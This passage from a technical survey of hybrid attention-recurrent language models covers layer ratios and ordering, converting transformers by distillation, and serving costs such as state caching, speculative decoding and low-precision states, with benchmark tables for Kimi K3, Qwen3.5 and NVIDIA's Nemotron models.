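Every hybrid predicted text better than either pure model, even the one with a single attention layer. A 1:1 ratio gave the lowest loss, but Bae and colleagues recommend about 5:1 as a compromise between loss and speed. Accuracy differences of a point or less probably mean little here. Among their 350-million-parameter models, the 1:1 hybrid again had the lowest loss, but the 3:1 hybrid had the highest accuracy.

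The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer who judges a hybrid only by general language tests may keep too few attention layers, because the number of these layers can greatly affect recall while hardly changing the test scores. Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next, with three recurrent layers for each attention layer, have a larger share of attention layers than Jamba.

### Alternating against parallel

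Bae and colleagues also compared parallel and alternating arrangements at the same training compute. Their parallel model had 11 pure Mamba-2 layers and two layers that ran half-sized attention and half-sized Mamba-2 side by side. It averaged 54.9 percent, compared with 54.0 for an alternating model with two full-sized attention layers and 52.0 for the transformer. Its cache at 8,000 tokens was also slightly smaller, at 38 MiB compared with 43 MiB.

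Some of this lead may come from tuning, because Bae and colleagues tried several ways of combining the two outputs before settling on one. In models with parallel heads in every layer, their rebuilt versions of Hymba's and Falcon-H1's blocks averaged 52.4 and 53.6 percent, and their own best block averaged 54.9. The range among these parallel designs was larger than the gap between the parallel and alternating models. Normalizing the two outputs mattered most, because attention and Mamba-2 produce numbers of different sizes and the larger ones can dominate the combined result. Giving attention a larger share of the layer's width also improved quality.

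### Position in the stack

In the same study, a model with one attention layer and 12 Mamba-2 layers worked best with the attention layer in the middle. Moving an attention layer to the front made hybrids worse than the pure models at every ratio tested. Bae and colleagues found that attention in early layers spreads its weight almost evenly over the text, and suspect that this conflicts with Mamba's focus on nearby tokens. Another possible reason is that an attention layer at the front can compare only isolated tokens. The copying method described earlier needs one layer to gather neighboring tokens before a second can search for the same sequence elsewhere.

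*The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (Cooper, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that no order of layers is best for every task. Cooper, Ma and colleagues treat an attention layer as any function of a limited window of tokens, and a recurrent layer as any rule that updates a state of limited size. They prove that for every order of these layers, there is a task that a model with that order can solve with less memory than a model of the same depth with any other order.

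Their simplest example starts with a list of items, followed by the index of one item and then a long stretch of blanks. At the end, the model must output the chosen item. Suppose there are 1,000 items of 10 bits each, and the blanks extend beyond the attention window. If attention comes first, it finds the item while the list is still in its window, and the recurrent layer carries only that item's 10 bits across the blanks. If the recurrent layer comes first, it has to hold all 10,000 bits until the index arrives, because the attention layer can no longer reach the list by the end of the blanks.

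Small trained models behaved similarly. On a retrieval task divided into segments, models with the predicted layer order reached perfect accuracy, while those with the next best order stayed below 50 percent. In models with four or five layers, success depended on whether the layers appeared in that order, even with others in between. On a recall task, an eight-layer model that began with attention beat every eight-layer model that had all its attention layers at the end.

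Bae and colleagues measured prediction of ordinary text, so this last result does not refute their advice. The theorem also matters less for full attention, which has no window and could reach the list from the end of the text. But the theorem may help explain why a simple repeating pattern works well. A stack of 48 layers that repeats three recurrent layers and one attention layer contains every alternating order of up to 23 layers, so it has the right order for many tasks.

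### Removing parts from trained hybrids

Switching off one mechanism at a time in a trained model is another way to find out what each contributes. Borobia and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-0.8B and Falcon-H1-0.5B. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25 percent, and GSM8K contains math word problems.

| Model | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, complete | 7.6 | 48.9% | 35% |
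| Without Gated DeltaNet layers | 268,337 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Without attention layers | 625 | 21.4% | 0% |
| Falcon-H1, complete | 5.6 | 56.8% | 40% |
| Without Mamba-2 paths | 295 | 22.4% | 3% |
| Without attention paths | 17.7 | 22.8% | 0% |

Falcon-H1 and Qwen3.5 both use attention and recurrence, since removing either one reduced MMLU scores to the level of guessing. Predicting ordinary text depended much more on the recurrent part. The Falcon-H1 results are more informative because the researchers switched off one path in each layer and left everything else in place. In Qwen3.5, they skipped whole layers, including the feed-forward networks, and had to skip 18 layers to remove recurrence but only six to remove attention.

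Skipping Qwen3.5's six attention layers was somewhat worse than skipping six typical layers. Perplexity was about 620 without the attention layers, compared with an average of 350 in four of five control trials that each skipped six random layers. In the fifth, the six included the model's first layer, and perplexity reached 204,370. This one trial raised the control average to 41,154, so that average is not good evidence that the attention layers are unusually dispensable.

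These experiments show only what a particular trained model depends on. A model trained without attention from the start would have learned to manage without it, at least for predicting ordinary text.

### What small models leave open

With small models, developers can hold data, size and training method constant and change only the architecture, which would cost far too much with large models. Small models are useful for finding large effects, such as the loss of recall without attention, but some effects appear only above a certain size. Wang and colleagues left out the recall results for their 340-million-parameter models because none of these models could recall much, so a study limited to that size would have missed their main finding.

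Another limitation is that Wang and colleagues used texts of at most 4,096 tokens, whereas Qwen3-Next accepts 262,144. It is unclear whether the ratio that preserved recall in their experiments would also do so in much longer texts.

A ratio may also have a different effect in a deeper model, because the same ratio gives it more attention layers. The billion-parameter hybrid of Bae and colleagues has seven attention layers at 1:1, while an 80-layer model has ten at 7:1. If a task requires a certain number of successive lookups, as in the theorem about chains of lookups, the number of attention layers matters more than their share. This would favor higher ratios in large models, but none of these studies tested it.

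Microsoft's researchers estimated the effect of scale by fitting curves to the losses of models with up to 3.4 billion parameters. When they fixed the size at one billion parameters and added only data, the curves for the transformer and the hybrids leveled off at nearly the same loss, so the hybrids' advantage would eventually disappear. When they increased size and data together, the transformer's curve leveled off at a loss of 0.64 and the curve for the design behind Phi-4-mini-flash at 0.58, so that design's advantage would last. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the measured range.

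### Converting a trained transformer

A developer can avoid most of the cost of training a hybrid by starting with a finished transformer. The usual method is to replace some of its attention layers with recurrent ones, then train the result to imitate the original (distillation). Spacing the remaining attention layers evenly is simplest, but the original model may have learned to do its lookups in particular layers. There are about 1.2 million ways to choose which seven layers of a 28-layer model keep attention, too many to test one by one.

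NVIDIA's Jet-Nemotron chose its layers with an automated search called PostNAS, which first trains a larger network that contains the alternatives. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, propose a much cheaper method, FlashMorph. It first trains a recurrent replacement for every attention layer, and then gives each layer l a gate α between 0 and 1 that mixes the two outputs:

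$$H^{(l)}=\alpha^{(l)}H^{(l)}_{\text{attention}}+(1-\alpha^{(l)})\,H^{(l)}_{\text{recurrent}}$$

All gates start at 1, which reproduces the original transformer. Training then adjusts only the gates, using long documents with hidden passkeys that the model must repeat at the end. The loss penalizes the sum of the gates and any deviation from the original model's internal vectors, so a gate stays high only where attention is hard to replace. The layers with the highest gates keep their attention, and further distillation and training on long texts repair the rest.

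Because all gates change together, the method accounts for layers that can substitute for each other. Two layers might do the same job, so that only removing both does harm. Methods that test one layer at a time would not detect this.

Lan and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which attention layers to keep in Qwen3-1.7B at a ratio of 3:1. KL-LS and HALO are earlier methods that score one layer at a time. The last column gives accuracy on the hardest of three tests of finding one item in about 128,000 tokens.

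| Choice of layers | GPU hours to choose | Common sense | Retrieval from documents | Hidden item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | – | 62.0% | 67.9% | 0% |
| Even spacing | 0 | 62.9% | 58.1% | 16.4% |
| PostNAS | 2,561 | 62.5% | 65.7% | 57.2% |
| KL-LS | 1,072 | 61.8% | 54.5% | 9.4% |
| HALO | 15.4 | 62.2% | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| FlashMorph | 2.1 | 62.1% | 68.1% | 94.4% |

The choice of layers hardly affected scores on common-sense questions but greatly affected retrieval. The original transformer scored zero on finding the hidden item because the text was too long for it. FlashMorph's lead in the last column may be partly due to the data used to select its layers, since finding a passkey is almost the same task as the test. HALO matched FlashMorph on documents. In a smaller model with 600 million parameters, HALO found more hidden items than FlashMorph at 128,000 tokens.

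These models used Lightning Attention, a recurrent layer with the same fixed decay as RetNet. Wang and colleagues had found almost no recall in hybrids with fixed-decay layers, but the converted models retrieved well. Making the decay depend on the input may therefore matter less when a hybrid inherits trained attention layers in the right places. Replacing Lightning Attention with Gated DeltaNet, which has input-dependent decay, raised FlashMorph's score on documents only from 68.1 to 70.2 percent.

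The best selection also depends on the task. In *Distill-then-Replace*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a separate hybrid for each task. They trained a recurrent replacement for every layer, then tried each replacement in turn, kept the one that gave the highest score on validation questions, and repeated until the score fell below a chosen limit. Across three transformers, three types of recurrent layer and 18 tasks, the best hybrid matched or beat the original model in 132 of the 162 combinations.

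Many of these hybrids are still almost entirely transformers. On GSM8K, the best versions replaced only one to three of 28 to 32 layers, which saves at most about a tenth of the cache. The best versions replaced the most layers on yes-or-no questions and medical questions, at 13 of 32. The results show that some attention layers are unnecessary for a given task, but not that a 3:1 hybrid would perform equally well.

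### Conversion without attention

In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues at Apple (2026) removed all the attention layers from Pythia-1B, converting it into a model with only Mamba-2 layers. Direct distillation failed, with a perplexity above 100, so they used two stages. They first replaced softmax attention with linear attention and trained a small network to transform the queries and keys until the new layers' outputs resembled the old ones. They then used the result to initialize the Mamba-2 layers. The keys, queries and values took the corresponding roles in Mamba-2, the decay started at 1, and the additional parts of the Mamba block initially had no effect. Finally, they trained almost the whole model on ordinary text.

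The conversion used 10 billion tokens, about 3 percent of the original training data. The converted model reached a perplexity of 14.01, compared with 13.86 for the original. These figures replace those in an earlier version of the paper, where a programming error kept the decay from training properly.

The near-equal perplexity is misleading. It was measured on held-out text from the same collection used for the conversion, which probably favored the converted model, and perplexity is a poor measure of recall. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 42.1 to 32.7 percent. Moudgil and colleagues attribute this to weaker recall, because the missing word appears earlier in about 80 percent of the passages. The model also lost about five points each on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts.

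Keeping some attention in every layer creates a different risk, that the model may barely use the other mechanism. Several conversion methods, such as LoLCATs and Liger, apply softmax attention to a window of recent tokens and linear attention to everything older. Borobia and colleagues cite work by Benfeghoul and colleagues, who found that some models converted in this way bypass their linear part and rely mainly on the window. Nearby tokens are enough to predict most text, so training can reduce the loss without making the linear part useful. Such a model can score well on short tests but has hardly any access to older text. Switching off the recurrent part, as Borobia and colleagues did, would reveal the problem. Their two hybrids, trained with both mechanisms from the start, did not have it.

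### Choosing the mechanism for each token

All the designs described so far fix the role of attention in advance, but most tokens do not require a lookup. *Multi-Mixer Models* (Li, Trockman and colleagues, 2026) presents Oryx, a model developed at Google that can switch between attention and a recurrent mechanism at any point in the text. Each layer computes one set of keys and values, uses it to update both a KV cache and a recurrent state, and then produces its output with either mechanism. Only the queries and a few small components are separate, so the two mechanisms share more than 90 percent of the parameters. During training, Li and colleagues divided texts into chunks of 128 tokens and randomly assigned about a quarter of the chunks to attention.

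The tested models had 1.4 billion parameters, and the texts were about 2,000 tokens long. The switching versions processed the document in recurrent mode and used attention only for the question and answer, or for the last 2.5 percent of the text when there was no separate question.

| Model | Retrieval from documents | Hidden items |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 42.6% | 94.8% |
| Mamba-2 | 30.4% | 46.5% |
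| Gated DeltaNet | 32.8% | 57.2% |
| Oryx, Mamba-2 then attention | 43.9% | 85.1% |
| Oryx, Gated DeltaNet then attention | 41.4% | 97.5% |

On documents, both versions came close to the transformer or passed it, but Oryx scored only 30.5 percent when the order was reversed, with attention for the document and Mamba-2 for the question. The model apparently needs attention mainly when it looks something up, and much less when it first reads the text. This agrees with the earlier experiment, in which using attention only at repeated tokens restored most of the recall.

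Oryx saves computation but not memory, since it must keep both the full cache and the state in case a later token needs attention. It also has no mechanism yet for deciding when to switch, so the researchers set the switching point by hand in these tests.

*STILL* (2026), by Meng, Huo and colleagues, converts a trained transformer and gives each head a fixed number of places in the cache. Some hold the most recent tokens, and the rest hold older tokens that seem important. All other tokens go into a recurrent state. *NeurIPS 2026* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, describes how the selection works. Within a window of recent text, the head computes its attention weights for each token twice, with and without the token's own entry. A large change gives the token a high score. At the end of each chunk, the highest-scoring tokens keep their places permanently. With 224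 places for older tokens and a text of at most 56 chunks, for example, each chunk could keep four.

The score has to predict which tokens will matter for later text. In a direct test, between 63 and 85 percent of the selected tokens, depending on the head, were ones that full attention later relied on. The most frequently selected tokens included negations such as "not", modal verbs, and words such as "all" and "nothing".

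Conversion took only 40 million tokens of training. With Llama 3.1 8B, the converted model averaged 74.7 percent on five common-sense and science tests, compared with 73.2 for the original, and used 80 percent less memory at 16,000 tokens. On MMLU, it scored 61.3 percent, compared with 46.9 for Liger. However, the head selects what to keep before the model has processed the later text that may depend on it. If the head drops a number from the middle of a long report when that chunk ends, and a question about the number comes 10,000 tokens later, only the recurrent state can supply the answer.

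## Memory, speed and serving costs

Fewer operations and a smaller cache do not necessarily make a model faster, because a server also has to move data between memory and processors, pass results between GPUs and start hundreds of small GPU programs for every token. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) shows how much these steps matter. It describes how developers adapted SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, to K3, which has 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers.

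Fifteen stages of software improvements raised K3's generation speed for a single user from 44 tokens per second to about 113, with the same trained model. Of the 68 tokens per second gained, 28 came from faster communication between GPUs and only 10 from new computing routines from NVIDIA. Doubling the number of GPUs helped much less. *Kimi K3 Is Here*, a launch post from vLLM, another open-source serving program, reports 111 tokens per second on eight GPUs and 118 on 16. SGLang's maximum prefill throughput rose by a factor of about 1.7 when each of eight GPUs ran its own group of complete layers, instead of all eight working on every layer together.

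### Kimi K3's memory in numbers

K3's 24 MLA layers need about 27 KB of cache per token on each GPU, or 1.125 KB per layer. If all 93 layers used MLA, they would need about 105 KB. The 69 KDA layers instead have a recurrent state of about 54 MB per request on each GPU, regardless of the request's length. These figures from LMSYS assume that eight GPUs share the work of every layer.

| Length of text | MLA in all 93 layers | K3's cache | K3's state | K3's total |
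|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 tokens | 73 MB | 19 MB | 54 MB | 73 MB |
| 10,000 tokens | 1.05 GB | 0.27 GB | 0.05 GB | 0.32 GB |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 105 GB | 27 GB | 0.05 GB | 27 GB |

K3 saves no memory at about 700 tokens. At 10,000 tokens it saves 69 percent, but that is only 0.7 GB. At a million tokens it saves 74 percent, or 78 GB, which can determine whether a request fits on the GPU.

The totals also depend on how the server stores the cache. The KDA state can be split by head, but all the heads in an MLA layer share one compressed record, so each of the eight GPUs normally holds a full copy of it. In SGLang's test, this copying left room for 1.5 million tokens, enough for only one conversation of a million tokens. When the developers replayed real coding-agent sessions, throughput collapsed at 16 simultaneous sessions. They then divided the cache by position, so that each GPU stored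 the entries for every eighth token. Capacity rose to 12.2 million tokens, and throughput kept increasing up to 48 sessions.

With the cache divided this way, one request's state takes as much memory as 16,000 tokens of cache, compared with 2,000 before. LMSYS found that the number of states then limits how many requests can run at once. Many short requests need memory mainly for states, while a few long ones need it mainly for cache. SGLang therefore offers a shared memory pool, so operators don't have to choose a fixed split when the server starts.

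### Reusing the start of a prompt

An agent sends almost the same history at every step. Prefix caching lets a server process a shared beginning once and reuse the result. This is simple with attention because later tokens don't change the keys and values of earlier ones. The server can cut the cache at any token and let several requests share the part before the cut.

A recurrent state contains only the latest summary of the text. Suppose one request consists of passages A, B, C and D, and another of A, B, C and E. After the first request, the state includes D, and the layer cannot run backwards to recover the state after C. To reuse its work on A, B and C for the second request, the server needs a copy of the state from exactly that point. Saving a copy at every token would take 2,000 times as much memory as K3's cache, so servers save states only at selected points, called checkpoints.

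vLLM previously tied these points to its storage blocks, which covered several thousand tokens for recurrent layers. With blocks of 4,000 tokens, for example, two requests that shared their first 3,900 tokens could reuse none of them. The redesign for K3 can save a state partway through a block. A later request copies the state before adding its own tokens, which leaves the original intact for other requests.

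vLLM always saves the state at the end of a prompt, because the next turn of a conversation usually starts by repeating that prompt. It can also save states at regular intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens. For a million-token text, that means about 31 checkpoints, which take 1.7 GB per GPU, or 6 percent of the size of K3's cache. A request that diverges between two checkpoints may still have to reprocess almost 32,000 tokens. A third rule covers material that many users share, such as a set of tool instructions. When a passage appears for the second time, vLLM saves the state at its end, so the third request can skip it.

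vLLM left prefix caching off by default for K3 at launch because the design was still changing, and its launch posts do not report how much time it saves. *FrontierReplay* (2026) points out that vLLM, SGLang and two research systems all have to interrupt prefill wherever they want to save a state. It avoids these interruptions by using the recurrence to reconstruct the states it needs. Some approximate methods avoid them too, for example by reprocessing only the last part of the shared text, but they change the model's output on long texts.

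### Faster prefill with FlashKDA

Text that matches no checkpoint has to go through prefill. AESOP Academy (2026) reports that Moonshot's FlashKDA runs the KDA part of prefill 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as the flash-linear-attention library on NVIDIA's H20 GPUs. The gain was largest for batches of texts with different lengths, which are normal on a server.

The speed-up does not apply to the MLA layers or the experts, so prefill as a whole gains less. The speed-up may also differ on other chips, because NVIDIA's H20 has much less computing power than the H100 but similar memory speed. Chen, Li and colleagues released the code as *FlashKDA* (2026). It requires heads of width 128 and a GPU of the H100's generation or newer. Shikhar Mishra, an independent programmer, later made it faster on the H100, and vLLM adopted those improvements within a day.

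### The cost of rewriting the state

During decoding, a recurrent layer normally reads its whole state and writes it back for every token. *ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) calculates the resulting memory traffic in Nemotron-3-Super, an NVIDIA hybrid with 40 Mamba-2 layers and eight attention layers. Each Mamba-2 layer has a state of 4 MiB per request, so reading and writing all 40 states moves 320 MiB per token. The eight attention layers together read 4 KiB for every earlier token, so the recurrent layers move more data than the attention layers until the context reaches 81,920 tokens.

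This matters most on a busy server, because each request has its own states and its own cache. When Nemotron-3-Super handled 256 requests at once, its recurrent layers took more time than any other part of the model on texts of up to about 100,000 tokens.

ReplaySSM reduces this traffic by writing the state less often. It keeps an older copy of the state, S₀, together with the inputs of the h tokens since then. For Mamba-2, the current state is

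$$S_t=\gamma_0\,S_0+\sum_{j=1}^{h}\gamma_j\,v_j k_j^{\top}$$

where γ₀ is the total decay since the copy and γ_j the decay since token j. The layer doesn't have to build this matrix to produce its output. It can apply the query to S₀ and handle the recent tokens in the attention form described earlier. After 16 tokens, it folds the stored inputs into the state and writes the result to memory. Gated DeltaNet works the same way, except that the layer stores each token's correction instead of its value.

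Over those 16 tokens, ordinary decoding reads and writes the state 16 times, while ReplaySSM reads it 16 times but writes it only once. Counting the traffic for stored inputs, ReplaySSM reduces memory traffic in Nemotron-3-Super's recurrent layers by about 42 percent. The table shows the speedup of a complete decoding step over a tuned version of vLLM.

| Model | Recurrent to attention layers | 1 request | 32 requests | 256 requests |
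|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 21 to 4 | 0.98× | 1.16× | 1.47× |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 40 to 8 | 0.96× | 1.06× | 1.42× |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 24 to 8 | 0.99× | 1.08× | 1.27× |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 36 to 12 | 0.96× | 1.09× | 1.20× |

With a single request, the method was slightly slower than ordinary decoding. At that load, the state updates used less than a quarter of the available memory bandwidth, so moving less data did not help. At 256 requests, the Nemotron models gained more than the Qwen models, probably in part because a larger share of their layers is recurrent. Liou and colleagues did not test K3, but SGLang uses the same idea for K3's speculative decoding.

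### Undoing rejected guesses

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The server keeps the proposals before the first rejected one. An attention layer can drop the cache entries of the rejected tokens, but a recurrent layer has already mixed those tokens into its state.

The usual remedy is to save a copy of the state after every proposed token. In K3, one head's state takes 64 KB, so checking eight tokens requires 512 KB per head and layer, or about 430 MB per request across all the heads and layers on one GPU. Storing the eight tokens' inputs instead takes 16 KB per head and layer, or about 14 MB in total. Once the server knows which tokens the model accepted, it updates the saved state using only those tokens' inputs.

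For K3, LMSYS reports that this allows several times as many simultaneous requests but does not speed up each decoding step. An early version recalculated the decay with a slightly different formula, so the state gradually drifted while the output still looked correct. The final version reuses the original decay values and produces exactly the same state as ordinary decoding.

For a single user, speculative decoding raised K3's speed from 118 to 370 tokens per second in vLLM and from about 113 to 423 in SGLang. vLLM's published test command selects text that is easy to predict, so speeds are probably lower in other uses. The model accepted about 4.7 tokens per step in coding but only 2.6 in creative writing.

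On a busy server, checking tokens that the model then rejects takes time away from other requests. In SGLang's chat test, the model rejected about five of every eight tokens it checked. Using the draft model's confidence to decide which tokens to check raised throughput at 256 requests by 68 percent for chat and 24 percent for mathematics.

Saving copies of the state can make speculative decoding slower than ordinary decoding. With 256 requests, Nemotron-3-Super generated 6,807 tokens per second without speculation. Checking two tokens at a time raised this to 9,551, but checking eight reduced it to 5,644. With 512 requests and four tokens at a time, ReplaySSM had 1.85 times the throughput of vLLM's speculative decoding on Nemotron-3-Super and 2.10 times on Qwen3.5-122B.

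Results for small batches can be misleading. *Snakes and Ladders* (2024) reported producing six tokens with 1.47 times the resources needed for one. When Liou and colleagues tested its two methods with 256 requests, both took longer to update the state than vLLM's method, which saves copies of the state.

### Rounding errors that carry forward

Storing each number in fewer bits also reduces memory traffic, but it introduces rounding errors. In a KV cache, the error in a stored key or value stays the same size. A recurrent layer uses its rounded state to compute the next one, so errors carry forward. If D_t is the accumulated error after token t and e_t the new rounding error, then in Mamba-2

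$$D_t=\alpha_t\,D_{t-1}+e_t$$

If α is always 0.99 and every rounding error has the same size and direction, the accumulated error approaches 100 times a single error. Stochastic rounding avoids this bias by rounding up or down at random. A number 30 percent of the way from one representable value to the next has a 30 percent chance of being rounded up. The errors partly cancel, and the accumulated error is typically about seven times a single error. With ordinary rounding, 8-bit states in both Qwen models broke down completely before 128,000 tokens. Stochastic rounding prevented this.

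ReplaySSM can also keep two copies of the state, a coarse one for computing outputs and a more precise one for updates, so errors in the coarse copy never enter later states. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, a single 4-bit state lowered accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points across the four models. Using 4 bits for outputs and 16 for updates reduced the loss to 2.4 points. A single 8-bit state with stochastic rounding lowered accuracy by about one point, which is within the noise of the test.

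A single 4-bit state hurt scores more as answers got longer. On Nemotron-3-Super, it lowered scores by at most two points on questions that normally needed shorter answers, but by 28 points on the quarter that needed the longest. Part of the overall loss came from unfinished answers, as about 21 percent reached the length limit, compared with 6 percent at full precision.

Tests with long inputs and short answers do not reveal this problem. On prompts of about 130,000 tokens, no low-precision format changed the score by more than 0.3 points. Liou and colleagues computed prefill at full precision, so rounding began only with the first output token. Developers who want to store states in fewer bits therefore need to test long outputs as well as long inputs.

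### Moving a conversation to another model

A service may start a conversation with a cheap model and switch to a better one for a difficult question. The second model normally has to process the entire history again. Several methods instead translate the first model's memory into a form the second can use.

A hybrid model's memory of earlier tokens has three parts: the KV cache, the recurrent states and the short convolution histories, which hold the last few inputs to each recurrent layer. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond K/V Caches* that these parts affect one another. An error in a convolution history changes the next keys and values, and therefore what the layer writes to its state. New tokens soon replace the convolution history, but the effect on the state can last.

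They also found that reproducing the second model's state more accurately does not necessarily improve the text it writes next, so they trained their translation on the second model's outputs. For inputs of 16,000 tokens, the handoff was about 22 times as fast as the alternative. That figure covers only the handoff and assumes the first model has already processed the text.

*LatentPort* (2026) transferred a conversation from a 4-billion-parameter hybrid to a 9-billion-parameter one. Copying the recurrent state unchanged worked surprisingly well, even though a learned translation matched the larger model's state more closely. *CacheBridge* (2026) translates most of the history and has the new model process the last part itself.

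Repeated switching between models creates another problem, because a model may receive a translation of an earlier translation. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) avoids this by letting each model keep its own memory and translating only the turns it missed. To bring the receiving model's recurrent state up to date, the server can either translate the other model's current state or run the receiving model's own KDA update over the translated turns.

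### Adapting recurrent layers to TPUs

FlashKDA is designed for NVIDIA GPUs. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, do most of their arithmetic in larger matrix units, so they need different software. *FlyWheel* (2026) provides TPU routines for existing layers, including Gated DeltaNet.

*Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) changes the layer to suit the chip. It widens the keys to 256 channels and lets several value heads share the same keys and write strengths, which reduces the number of delta-rule equations to solve. Each group of 64 channels has its own decay rate, a compromise between Gated DeltaNet and KDA.

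The new layer ran 2.1 to 2.6 times as fast as KDA in MaxText, an open-source training program for TPUs. Training whole models of 6.5 to 63 billion parameters was only 11 to 24 percent faster, because the rest of each model took as long as before. At 12.5 billion parameters, models with the new layer predicted text as well as models with KDA, and at other sizes their perplexity was within 3 percent of KDA's. That limit is loose, because the best alternating hybrid among Bae and colleagues' billion-parameter models had a perplexity only about 2.5 percent lower than the transformer's.

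## NVIDIA's Mamba-Transformer models

NVIDIA has been combining Mamba-2 with attention since 2024, first in models of 8 billion parameters and by 2026 in one of 550 billion. It also trained ordinary transformers on the same data as the early models, which shows how the design affects accuracy. It compared the later models with other companies' finished products, so those results don't separate the effect of the Mamba-2 layers from several other causes.

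### Four architectures on the same data

In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, a Mamba-2 model and a hybrid, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens with the same training settings. A shorter run of 1.1 trillion tokens also included the original Mamba, which they then dropped because it trained almost three times as slowly as Mamba-2.

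The hybrid has 24 Mamba-2 layers, four attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers. Attention makes up only 7 percent of the total because NVIDIA counts feed-forward networks as separate layers, but there are just six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. Waleffe and colleagues chose this mix by testing small models. At 130 million parameters, prediction was best when about 8 percent of the layers were attention, and the same was true at 840 million. They found no arrangement significantly better than spacing the attention layers evenly and starting with a Mamba layer, which supplies information about word order.

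| Model | Average of 12 tasks | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, five examples | RULER at 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 53.2% | 45.7% | 50.1% | 77.6% |
| Mamba-2 | 54.7% | 47.3% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Hybrid | 55.8% | 51.5% | 53.6% | 82.0% |

The hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 tasks. The pure Mamba-2 model also had a higher average than the transformer but scored 25 points lower on RULER, which tests retrieval. The hybrid had a higher MMLU score than the transformer, but five solved examples in the prompt raised it by only 2.1 points, compared with 4.4 for the transformer and 1.5 for Mamba-2.

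In the shorter training run, the pure Mamba models did much worse than the transformer on MMLU. With five examples in the prompt, Mamba-2 scored 29 percent, close to chance, while the transformer scored 46 percent. When the researchers removed the lettered options and compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, all three models scored 38 to 39 percent. The Mamba models had apparently learned as much as the transformer but could not match an answer to its letter. Longer training closed most of the gap on the lettered questions.

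Longer training did not fix copying. In the phone book task described earlier, the transformer was almost perfect up to its training length of 4,096 tokens, but Mamba-2 still began to fail at about 1,000. The wrong numbers in the shorter run often shared several digits with the right ones, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory". Giving the name before the phone book helped only partly. Small Mamba models trained specifically on lookups in this order had done them perfectly, so general training on text may not teach a model to use a name given in advance. The hybrid was perfect up to 5,500 tokens, and a version trained further on long texts could search phone books of more than 150,000 tokens.

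On longer inputs, the results were mixed. After training on 50 billion more tokens, the hybrid scored 69.9 percent on RULER at 32,000 tokens, compared with 56.5 for the transformer. Nearly half of that lead comes from one of the 13 tasks, in which the transformer tended to copy the answer from the example in the prompt. On tasks with real documents, the transformer was slightly ahead, 45.6 percent to 44.2. It did best on questions that combine several documents, such as those in HotpotQA (48.2 to 41.9). Waleffe and colleagues suspect that irrelevant documents confuse the recurrent states because the question comes only at the end.

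The paper's best-known speed figure, that the hybrid generates tokens up to eight times as fast as the transformer, is predicted for long texts rather than measured. The Mamba-2 layers are only part of the reason for this speedup. The hybrid's four attention layers have eight key-value heads each, whereas the transformer apparently has 32 in each of its 32 layers, which makes its cache 32 times as large. Having fewer attention layers accounts for a factor of eight, and sharing keys and values between heads, which a transformer can also do, accounts for the remaining factor of four.

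### Nemotron-H

*Nemotron-H* (2025) applied the design to models trained on far more text, with 15 trillion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model and 20 trillion for a 56-billion-parameter one. Neither uses a mixture of experts, so all parameters are active for every token.

NVIDIA trained a matching transformer, Nemotron-T-8B, on the same data as the smaller hybrid. Across the report's 15 tests, the hybrid averages 64.0 percent and the transformer 63.7. The hybrid leads on eight tests and the transformer on seven, including all three that involve solving math problems. The hybrid's advantage is much smaller than in the earlier study. The tests and recipes differ, but the result is consistent with the curves Microsoft's researchers fitted to their own models, in which the hybrids' lead gradually disappeared as models of a fixed size were trained on more data. NVIDIA also gave an experimental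 pair of models the same instruction training, and they remained about equal, including on RULER at 131,072 tokens.

These are the only comparisons in NVIDIA's reports on its Mamba-Transformer models that change the architecture while keeping the training data the same. They support the claim that a model needs only a few attention layers to come close to a transformer's accuracy, at least at 8 billion parameters.

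With 65,536 tokens of input and 1,024 of output, NVIDIA's 56-billion-parameter model produced 2.4 times as many tokens per second on each GPU as Qwen-2.5-72B or Llama-3.1-70B. The 8-billion-parameter model was 1.8 times as fast as Qwen-2.5-7B and three times as fast as Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of comparison model changes the result by a factor of about 1.7. NVIDIA also ran its own models on different software, using an early implementation in its Megatron-LM library for them and vLLM for the others. It expected further tuning to increase the lead.

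NVIDIA then compressed the larger model to fit into the 32 GB of memory on its GeForce RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. It removed layers to reduce the model to 47 billion parameters, then retrained it on 63 billion tokens. The compressed model kept only five of the ten attention layers and ran 20 percent faster, with almost the same scores on knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Scores on such tests barely drop when a model's recall gets worse, as the experiments with different layer ratios showed, so they are weak evidence that five attention layers are enough for long documents.

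Nemotron Nano 2, from August 2025, followed the same approach. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model and compressed it to 9 billion so that a single A10G GPU could process 128,000 tokens. The company reported up to six times the throughput of Qwen3-8B with about 8,000 tokens of input and 16,000 of output.

### From Nano to Ultra

The Nemotron 3 models replace ordinary feed-forward networks with mixtures of experts. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), most of the mixture-of-experts layers alternate with Mamba-2 layers, and the models have only a few attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes the attention layers as "anchors" that let information move between any two points in the text.

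| Model | Parameters, total and active | Mamba-2 layers | Attention layers | Training tokens | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
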